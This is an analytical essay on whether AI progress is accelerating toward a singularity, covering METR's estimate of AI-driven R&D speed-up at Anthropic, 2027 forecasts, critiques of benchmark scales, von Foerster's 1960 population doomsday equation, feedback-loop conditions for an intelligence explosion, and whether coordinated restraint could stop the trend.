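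Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability. Three showed strong evidence of it since 2023: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. For each of the three, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

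Several curves that keep bending upward predicted almost as well as a pair of straight lines, much as Nagy and colleagues found with the hardware record. Six-month forecasts therefore don't show whether progress will continue steadily at the new rate, as the straight lines imply, or reach a singularity in the mathematical sense, as a hyperbola implies.

The exception was WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fit its scores best. Developers haven't aimed their training at this kind of work, which may be why progress didn't speed up. But WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

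Part of the acceleration could also come from the tests. Researchers wrote many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning at about the time the reasoning models appeared. If those tests separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than older tests did, steady progress will look like acceleration. METR's chart may have a similar flaw, because it combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. The three measures that agree all rely heavily on mathematics and programming, so they could all be distorted in the same way.

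Pretraining loss is a newer piece of evidence that does not depend on tests of this sort. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how wrong its predictions are. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its models had predicted the company's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to training compute, predict a slowdown.

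This makes it harder to attribute all of the recent progress to reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which comes after pretraining. But the record covers only one company, one kind of text and less than a year of faster improvement. Also, nobody can reliably predict from a fall in loss whether a model will be able to do a month's work.

### From a speed-up at Anthropic to a forecast for 2027

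One possible cause of acceleration is that AI now does much of the work of AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's investigation of this at Anthropic from August to October 2026, which drew on about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

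The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

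METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so outsiders can't check most of the support for the report's conclusions. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

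Five days later, the AI Futures Project built a forecast on this estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that if AI causes 80% of a twofold speed-up, AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. That matches 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). The same calculation changes the ends of METR's range from 1.3 and 3 to 1.2 and 2.4, and gives 1.3 for all developers.

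The group then used several methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI increases their output | mid-2028 |
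| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost to software research from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration | sometime in 2027 |
| The group's own model, limited to futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

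All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, even the forecaster who expected the superhuman researcher soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Several depend on data from Anthropic, and the group names METR's report as the biggest influence on its change of mind. It also admits that staff may overrate how much AI helps them. The February date is the least reliable. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November at less than 4%. The date comes from the few simulated futures that had that speed-up, and the group now thinks the model was wrong.

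They may be right to trust the new measurement over the old model. But the measurement was very unlikely under that model, which is also a reason to recheck the result, and reasonable analyses range from hardly any speed-up to a nearly threefold one. If the true speed-up is the 1.4 that METR got from all developers, AI's contribution is much closer to what the group had expected.

Others who read METR's report were just as alarmed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stressed that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the pace that AI could plausibly have caused. She added that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if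 the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on how strongly improvements in AI speed up further research, which one measurement of the current pace can't establish.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, at first reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and organisational investment. In late November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview covered by The News International that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in its recent gains.

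Both statements can be true. Bloom and colleagues found that chipmakers needed 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law at the same pace. AI might likewise be doing a lot of research at Google while the overall rate stays level because each improvement gets harder to find. Or things may have changed in the weeks between them. The October report included measurements, while an executive's remark in an interview is weak evidence about a growth rate.

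### Equal multiples are not equal steps

All of these growth rates depend on the scale meaning the same thing along its whole length. METR's curve treats each doubling of task length as the same increase in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible function of it, and used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty rises with length.

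Tasks that take people longer were fairly steadily harder for these models over most of the range, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. The flexible curve also predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's curve did.

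Nguyen and Fithian found that this does not undermine the straight line. Their method scores each model's ability without reference to minutes. When they rescaled those scores to fit METR's chart, the two series nearly coincided, with an R-squared of 0.996. The models' steady improvement on this set of tasks is therefore real, but the labels in minutes are less trustworthy, especially for models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fell inside the flat stretch.

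The part of the curve beyond 30 hours, which nobody has seen, is a bigger risk to forecasts. If difficulty levels off again there, a small gain in ability could take models from two-day tasks to one-month tasks almost at once. If difficulty rises more steeply, horizons could stall even while models keep improving at the same rate. Every date for one-month tasks in the earlier table assumes that neither happens.

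Other critics go further and argue that no general measure of ability has a natural unit. Computation per dollar does have one, since twice as many calculations is twice as much computation. Earthquakes show why this matters. Each whole step of magnitude stands for about 32 times as much energy, so earthquakes of magnitude 5, 6 and 7 form a straight line when plotted by magnitude and an exponential when plotted by energy. Seismologists know how the two scales are related because energy is a physical quantity. In AI, the ECI climbs in roughly straight lines on an ordinary axis while time horizons climb exponentially over the same years, but there is no physical quantity researchers can use to determine which of them shows the amount of ability.

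The time people need to solve a problem probably rises very steeply as the problem gets harder for them. A student might solve one problem in ten minutes and need a week for another that a teacher considers only somewhat harder. If so, steady gains in AI ability would produce exponential growth in time horizons, and the exponential would partly reflect how people's working time grows with difficulty. This explains recent results more naturally than treating hours as a direct measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 managed tasks of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, less than three months later, managed tasks of about twelve. If hours measured ability directly, that gain would be larger than all previous progress in AI.

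The best reply is that hours matter in their own right. Employers pay for work by the hour, and an AI that can finish a week's project is useful in ways that one limited to an afternoon's work is not. The choice of axis also doesn't affect whether a prediction that AI will complete a particular month-long project by 2028 is true. Claims about speed depend more on the choice of scale. The twofold speed-up at Anthropic was measured in points on an index, and a different scale that ranked every model in the same order could make it larger, smaller or zero. The faster fall in pretraining loss has the same weakness if someone treats loss as a measure of intelligence.

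### Inside OpenAI and Google

Critics also object that METR's tasks are too unlike real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* raises this objection against people who share the chart as proof that AI will soon replace much of the professional workforce. METR has found that task length predicts AI success poorly in video understanding, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found it also predicts success poorly across a broad range of paid work.

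Until late 2026, nobody outside the AI companies had figures on the length of tasks that AI completes in actual research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how coding agents perform in the company's own laboratory, and Google released similar data with Gemini 4 Argon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared both sets of data with the task lengths, or horizons, expected from the same models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the expected horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons forecast earlier in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's.

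By Naam's reconstruction, the best model of 1 September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts those at about 12 and 9 minutes.

Critics have questioned his conversion from ECI scores to hours. It magnifies errors, because each extra point on the index multiplies the horizon. Still, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the conversion would have to be badly wrong to explain the whole gap.

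They have also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI and Google, so a large lead would weaken his case against the forecasts for 2027. But it wouldn't explain why OpenAI's and Google's models fall so far short of what their own scores predict.

The objection about impossible tasks is more damaging. Real research includes requests that nobody could fulfil, such as fixing a bug in someone else's system or making a bad idea work. In the earlier example, the model with a two-hour horizon at 50% success had an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If 15% of its tasks were impossible, it would need 94% success on the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would drop to about 5 minutes. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon at all, however able it was. A small share of impossible tasks could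 therefore explain much of the gap without any weakness in the models.

Task times also depend on who sets them. METR found that its own engineers did tasks on its code about ten times as fast as the outside experts it hired. If OpenAI and Google measure a task by how long their own staff would need, a 12-minute task there might count as two hours on METR's chart. These differences don't make the internal figures wrong, since a company that wants to replace its researchers also has to handle the vague and hopeless requests, if only by recognising them.

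The date of a milestone depends most on whether the gap between the tests and real work stays the same. If it stays at a factor of 33, real work would be about 22 months behind the tests, at 131 days per doubling. Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the horizon for real work is growing at a slower rate than the horizon on the tests. But the trend predicts slightly less than one doubling in four months, which is small enough that changes in which tasks OpenAI's staff gave to AI could account for much of the difference.

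## Does exponential growth lead to a singularity?

Exponential growth, however fast, never reaches infinity at a finite date. Some other curves do, and in Epoch AI's test they predicted six months of AI progress almost as well as straight lines did. Over decades, though, those curves differ enormously from straight lines.

### Three curves

Suppose that three quantities start at 1 and that each takes ten years to double for the first time:

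exponential: y = 2^(t/10)

double exponential: y = 2^(2^(t/10) − 1)

hyperbolic: y = 20 ÷ (20 − t)

Here t is time in years. The exponential grows about 7% a year forever. The double exponential's growth rate doubles every ten years. The hyperbola's growth rate is proportional to its level, so the rate is 5% a year at level 1, 10% at level 2 and 100% at level 20.

| | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
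|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling takes | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2nd doubling | 10 years | 5.8 years | 5 years |
| 3rd doubling | 10 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 10th doubling | 10 years | 1.4 years | 7 days |
| 100th doubling | 10 years | 52 days | far less than a billionth of a second |
| Time for the first 100 doublings | 1,000 years | 67 years | just under 20 years |

The double exponential grows extremely fast, but its formula gives a finite number for every date. Each doubling of the hyperbola takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 10 years, infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … never adds up to more than 20. At the 20-year mark, the formula divides by zero.

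The hyperbola belongs to a larger family, in which growth is proportional to a power of the current level:

dy/dt = c × y^a

If a quantity y starts at 1 and its rate of change is c × y^a, its growth depends on a. If a is 1, this is ordinary exponential growth. If a is greater than 1, y reaches infinity at time 1 ÷ ((a − 1) × c). With c at 5% a year, that takes 20 years if a is 2, 200 years if a is 1.1, and 2,000 years if a is 1.01.

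Kurzweil includes this result in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, but he doesn't think knowledge grows this way. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and he believes the data match a double exponential, which he derives from growing spending on computers. His own equations therefore contain no mathematical singularity, and he has to choose a threshold to get a date from them. He estimates in the appendix that machine intelligence will exceed biological intelligence by a factor of billions before 2050. That may well be more than people could follow, but the curve is as smooth there as anywhere else, and a higher threshold would give a later date.

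The "knee" that people often see in an exponential, where it seems to turn from nearly flat to nearly vertical, depends on the scale of the plot and disappears on a logarithmic axis. On a plot with linear axes that runs from year 0 to year 100, the exponential in the table rises about 1,000-fold and seems to take off around year 70, when it reaches an eighth of its final height. If the plot runs to year 200 instead, the curve seems to take off around year 170, and the whole first century looks flat. An exponential plotted this way up to the present will therefore seem to have just taken off, whenever the present is.

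A straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant growth rate, so it is not evidence of a singularity. If anything, it is evidence against hyperbolic growth, which would curve upward increasingly steeply on that scale. Kurzweil's 2001 chart did curve upward, but that does not establish hyperbolic growth, because a double exponential also curves upward. Computing power per dollar has also grown more slowly since 2005 than his accelerating curve predicted.

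The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten goes further in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, arguing that almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on the post, pointing out that the growth rate of the human population had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He is right about the past, but the most famous hyperbolic forecast was also about population, and it failed.

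### Friday, 13 November 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois forecast in *Science* that the world's population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a bottle multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off in an S-curve. The three argued that people are different because they can communicate. A larger population can cooperate better and invent more, which helps more people survive, and they in turn invent more. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes their model as

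dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1+k)

where N is the number of people and a₀ is a constant. If k were zero, growth would be exponential. The best fit put k at about 1, so that the growth rate was proportional to the population. The fitted solution was

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left.

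The team fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ onward, with a typical error of about 7%. The end date seemed to become more certain as data accumulated. The team calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years, but the forecast fails even at the late end of that margin. With the end date moved to 2032, the formula would still give more than 30 billion people today.

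The table compares the formula with the dates when the population passed each level, according to United Nations estimates reported in WATTBA's *Doomsday* (2026). The latest figure comes from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | 0.8 billion | 1 billion |
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
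| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| November 2022 | 45 billion | 8 billion |
| January 2026 | 205 billion | about 8.3 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 billion |

For a long time the forecast looked too low. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says that population began to fall behind the formula around 1993. Willms has population still ahead in 1994, so the two curves must have crossed around then.

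Growth had begun to slow much earlier. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula implied only 1.7% for 1968, so population was still growing faster than forecast when its growth rate began to fall. For about 25 years, anyone comparing only population totals with the forecast would have thought the trend was intact. The break is much clearer in the doubling times. Population took 47 years to grow from 2 billion to 4 billion. The formula implied that the next doubling would take about 26 years, but it took 48.

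The forecast depended on a feedback loop in which more people would produce better technology, and better technology would produce more people. The first link held well enough for farmers to feed a much larger population. The second failed because people with better prospects chose to have fewer children, a possibility that Cohen says von Foerster had not allowed for. WATTBA lists several reasons for the smaller families, including lower child mortality, easier access to contraception, and more schooling and paid work for women. Women had about five children on average in the 1960s and have just over two now.

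The population left the model's curve long before food or land ran out, so physical limits did not cause the failure. *End of the world in 2026?* argues that the model lacked an assumption of finite resources, which is a fair criticism of any curve that reaches infinity. The same post also finds that an end date near 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 fits the historical data reasonably well, which makes the predicted date look fragile.

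Von Foerster did not expect the doomsday to happen. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted to show that people should control population growth before the planet's limits stopped it. The 1960 article calculated that a stable population would require roughly halving the birth rate. The global birth rate is now slightly below half its 1960 level, mainly because of private decisions and without the worldwide control system that the article proposed.

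### World output and the year 2047

Population stopped following the hyperbola, but economic output might still follow one. The economist David Roodman tested this with estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE, when about 4 million people lived on roughly $400 a year each, to 2019, when output was $74 trillion. He fitted a model in which growth can speed up as output rises, and random shocks such as plagues and wars affect all later output.

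Starting from 2019, the fitted model reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Under the model, the probability that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69.

Even when a model makes an explosion nearly certain, shocks can move its date by thousands of years. Roodman also simulated alternative histories that all started from the output of 10,000 BCE. One exploded by 3000 BCE, and others had not done so by 5000 CE. When growth depends on the current level of output, an early setback also slows later growth.

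The model has a basis in standard economic theory, which can produce the same behaviour. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds 4 units to each input, raising each from 2 to 6. That triples the inputs and multiplies output by 9, to 36. Economists usually avoid this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, no matter how much a society spends on it.

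Roodman warns against taking the date literally. His 95% range assumes that the model has the right structure, and the model fits recent history poorly. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicts from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier. He interprets the infinity as a sign that the model leaves out something that becomes important at extreme speeds. New inventions take time to spread, for example, and production uses up natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that economic activity depletes, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is unstable over the long run and might "spike or plunge". He also concludes that people should take the prospect of explosive growth seriously without expecting infinite output.

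The change in family size may also explain why growth has become steadier. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although world output accelerated over the previous ten thousand. For most of that time, extra output supported more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output again. When richer families stopped having more children, extra output no longer led to more people.

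AI could replace that link, because a company can spend its revenue on more AI workers without waiting for children to grow up. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible route to another explosion. But we can't tell from twelve thousand years of economic data whether AI can replace the link. Roodman's date of 2047 also doesn't support Kurzweil's 2045, because Roodman extrapolated the value of output and Kurzweil the power of computers.

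### A chart that always ends today

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* also contains a chart of historical milestones that looks more like evidence of a singularity. It plots the time between each major event and the previous one against how long ago the event happened. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. Around 10,000 years ago, major inventions such as agriculture and the wheel came several thousand years apart, while a century ago the telephone and the computer came a few decades apart.

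The blogger Kevin Drum objected in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* that the chart stopped about 30 years before the book appeared in 2005. He extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been about a week apart. If the trend held, the singularity was already due, not 40 years away as Kurzweil claimed. Drum was not sceptical about AI, and he accepted Kurzweil's main argument about computing power.

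If the gap between successive events is about a third of the time from those events to the present, events 10,000 years ago are about 3,300 years apart, events a century ago are about 33 years apart, and events a month ago are about ten days apart.

Kurzweil replied by email that extending a line on such a chart is invalid because a logarithmic time axis can't continue into the future. The chart shows only that change accelerated in the past, he wrote, and a forecast should plot the trend on a linear time axis. He added that neither an exponential nor a double exponential reaches a mathematical singularity, though both eventually reach "fantastic levels".

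He is right about the axis, but this also means the chart can't support any date. Its horizontal axis measures years before the present, so the gaps between events shrink to nothing at the present, whenever somebody draws it. An inventor in 1900 could have listed the steam engine, the railway, the telegraph and the telephone, and drawn a similar line ending in 1900. Von Foerster's team at least estimated their end date from the data.

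The choice of milestones has a similar effect. People remember recent inventions in more detail, so they count the telephone and the computer separately but treat thousands of years of farming as one event. A list made this way would show some acceleration even if the pace of invention had never changed.

### When does self-improvement accelerate?

A better case for a singularity would require identifying a process that speeds itself up and measuring its strength. The British mathematician I. J. Good described such a process in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

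In a later post for CITP, Felten disputes the "unquestionably." If a self-improving machine's rate of improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after time T grows like T × log T, barely faster than a straight line. He finds it plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns of this kind, as playing chess does.

The condition for acceleration follows from the equation that Bloom and colleagues fitted to computer chips, in which rising difficulty (β) works against research effort (S): growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S. In the chip industry people supplied the effort. Suppose that AI supplies it, so that S grows with the AI's own ability A as A^φ. Then

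growth rate of A = α × A^(φ − β)

If φ is greater than β, AI ability follows a hyperbola. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if φ is smaller, progress slows down. In words, each doubling of AI ability has to multiply research effort by more than it multiplies the difficulty of the next doubling. The table shows what happens if difficulty doubles each time and the first doubling of ability takes a year:

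| Each doubling of ability multiplies research effort by | 2nd doubling takes | 3rd | 4th | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 months | 5.3 months | 3.6 months | infinite after 3 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 16 months | 21 months | 28 months | progress slows |

AI improves itself in all three cases, so the fact that AI now helps with AI research does not show which case applies.

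Even if effort triples each time, real progress would fall below the curve before the curve reached infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can reach infinity only if the generation time, the time for one trip around the feedback loop, quickly approaches zero. In the first row, the tenth doubling would take less than ten days. Developers would have to design, train and test better models in ever less time, and some of those steps take a while on any hardware. AI could still become vastly more capable before such delays mattered. The paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, and it finds that reaching infinity is harder than recent economic models suggest.

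### How strong is the loop?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, Naam (2026) calculated that AI's feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. His case rests on diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find, AI developers need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace, and they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and he says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and the data are poor.

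Six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asked what this implies about the loop if the amount of computing power stays fixed. He divided the loop into three stages:

| Stage | Davidson's change of view | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI provides more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought | AI labour grew a lot while test scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress |
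| More labour adds to total research effort | Slightly stronger | Progress sped up although the growth of training compute did not |
| More effort produces better AI | A bit stronger | Part of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier |

Davidson worries most about the middle stage. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a million of them could be waiting for the same chips. The speed-up at Anthropic is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps without extra compute. It doesn't test the milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that compute will limit progress to several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers couldn't discover them without bigger training runs. He concludes that the loop "could still go either way", and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project.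 Even without one, he expects progress to become much faster once AI can do all the research.

Naam saw no sign of acceleration in September, and METR's estimate weakens that part of his argument, at least for Anthropic. His claim about the strength of the loop is harder to refute. A doubled pace would prove that the loop can sustain itself only if nothing except AI had changed, but Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout. If AI research becomes three times as hard and a developer triples its effort with more chips and staff, the pace stays the same. If AI then doubles the total effort, the pace doubles. But if the developer had relied on AI alone, effort would have doubled while difficulty tripled, and progress would have slowed by a third. A doubled pace can therefore occur even when the loop can't sustain itself.

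Davidson doesn't estimate the loop's strength, so his essay can't confirm or rule out Naam's factor of five to ten. A series of measurements would be more informative than one estimate of the current pace. If each new generation of models sped up research by more than the last, and by more than the extra computing power and staff could explain, the condition would probably hold. Outsiders can't check this yet from the redacted version of METR's report.

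The answer also affects how much a funding pause would matter. Davidson's question assumes a fixed amount of computing power, which is roughly what developers would have if investors stopped paying for new chips. If the loop is strong enough, AI that could do its own research would keep improving at an increasing rate on the chips already installed. Kurzweil would then be right that the pause hardly mattered, though for a reason his chart doesn't show. If Naam is right, progress would slow, and using AI to do research would only make the slowdown milder.

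## Do the charts show that the outcome is inevitable?

Even a feedback loop strong enough to survive a funding pause would need chips and electricity, and people could decide not to supply them. Whether anyone can avoid the singularity therefore depends partly on what people can agree to do. Someone who calls progress in computing unstoppable might mean any of three things:

- The trend has survived shocks that nobody intended as a brake on computing, such as recessions.
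- The trend will continue if people keep acting as they have.
- Nobody could stop the trend, even by trying.

The record since 1945 is good evidence that recessions don't stop the trend. It also supports a forecast, with wide error margins, that computation will keep getting cheaper if companies keep investing and customers keep buying. But it can't show that nobody could stop the trend, because no group of governments or companies made a determined, coordinated attempt to stop it in the period the chart covers. Similarly, if a town has built more houses every decade for a century, through recessions and floods, that record helps predict next decade's building. But it doesn't show whether the council could stop construction by refusing permits, if the council has never tried.

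The closest thing to an attempt to slow the trend is the US limit on exports of advanced chips to China, in force since 2022, but it was meant to hold back only one country while American companies carried on.

### Competition and the lone abstainer

The best argument for inevitability is that so many companies and states want better computers that if one drops out, another can replace it. Intel made the record-setting chips on Jurvetson's chart until about 2009, when Nvidia overtook it, and designers of specialised AI chips are now overtaking Nvidia's graphics processors. The trend has continued through each change of leader. A company that stopped today would lose its customers to a rival, whose chip would be the next point on the chart.

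Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, makes an extreme version of this argument in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). It claims that the course of civilisation "has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic forces that nobody can avoid. *Human agency at stake*, a LessWrong post, summarises the position in two theses: people discover technologies rather than design them freely, and nobody controls the path that technology takes.

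Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, defends a more careful version. He wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and shapes society whatever people want. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that scholars who study an invention up close usually find people arguing and choosing, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody seems to control. He reconciles these findings by arguing that a society can ignore a new technology, but must eventually adopt it or lose out if a rival gains wealth or military power from it.

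His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, the government brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did without modern weapons for about 200 years. In 1853, an American fleet arrived with steamships and cannon, and within about 15 years Japan had a new government committed to modernising. Historians dispute how completely the guns had disappeared, but the American fleet clearly forced the change.

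Japan's experience is a warning to any country that gives up AI alone. It is much weaker evidence that an agreement among all the serious competitors would fail, because the pressure on Japan came from countries that had given up nothing. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined in the modern era, although appeals to national security are still powerful.

Cheaper computation would make such an agreement harder to enforce, so in this respect the chart does support the case for inevitability. Dafoe points out that the main ideas behind neural networks had to wait for cheap enough computation, after which any doctoral student could experiment with them. At the average rate on Jurvetson's chart, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $23 million in ten years and $520,000 in twenty. At first, only a few companies and governments could afford to break a ban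 on such runs, but eventually many universities could. Governments could also respond by limiting the production of advanced chips, which would slow the fall in price.

### The industry's shared timetable

Chipmakers kept Moore's law going partly by planning for it. In the early 1990s, the US Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing a roadmap of the improvements chips would need over the next 15 years. By the end of the decade, European and Asian manufacturers had joined the project. The last edition appeared in 2016.

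A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials and test equipment at the same time. A supplier that finishes early has no customers, and one that finishes late holds up everyone else. The roadmap gave suppliers a shared timetable, so each could invest in the expectation that the others would be ready too. Companies also feared falling behind the timetable, and Gordon Moore came to regard his law as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

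Kling, in *The Pessimist*, highlights a related argument by Tuomi that improvements in computing respond to demand and do not simply arrive from outside the economy. Demand and planning both make the trend depend on decisions that people could make differently, though this does not make it easy to stop.

The roadmap cannot explain the whole trend, because computation had been getting rapidly cheaper for nearly fifty years before the first edition and kept getting cheaper after the last. It is more useful as an example of fierce rivals on three continents coordinating the pace of a technology for two decades. But they did so because they all wanted faster chips, and an agreement to slow down would require them to give up sales.

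### Two technologies that people held back

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Its cases include solar geoengineering and nuclear power.

The usual proposal for solar geoengineering is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country could afford it alone, but none has tried.

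Opponents stopped geoengineering at an early stage. Before 2006, a taboo among scientists kept publications to one or two a year. Paul Crutzen, a prominent scientist, then broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Most climate scientists still opposed the idea, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against individual experiments. Without experiments, nobody could show that the method was safe, and governments would not use it without that evidence.

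This restraint has held without a worldwide ban, but it is weakening. In 2024, Harvard researchers abandoned a planned experiment and the city council of Alameda, California, halted another, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. But Semafor reports that several start-ups have apparently run their own tests, and *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) describes growing investment.

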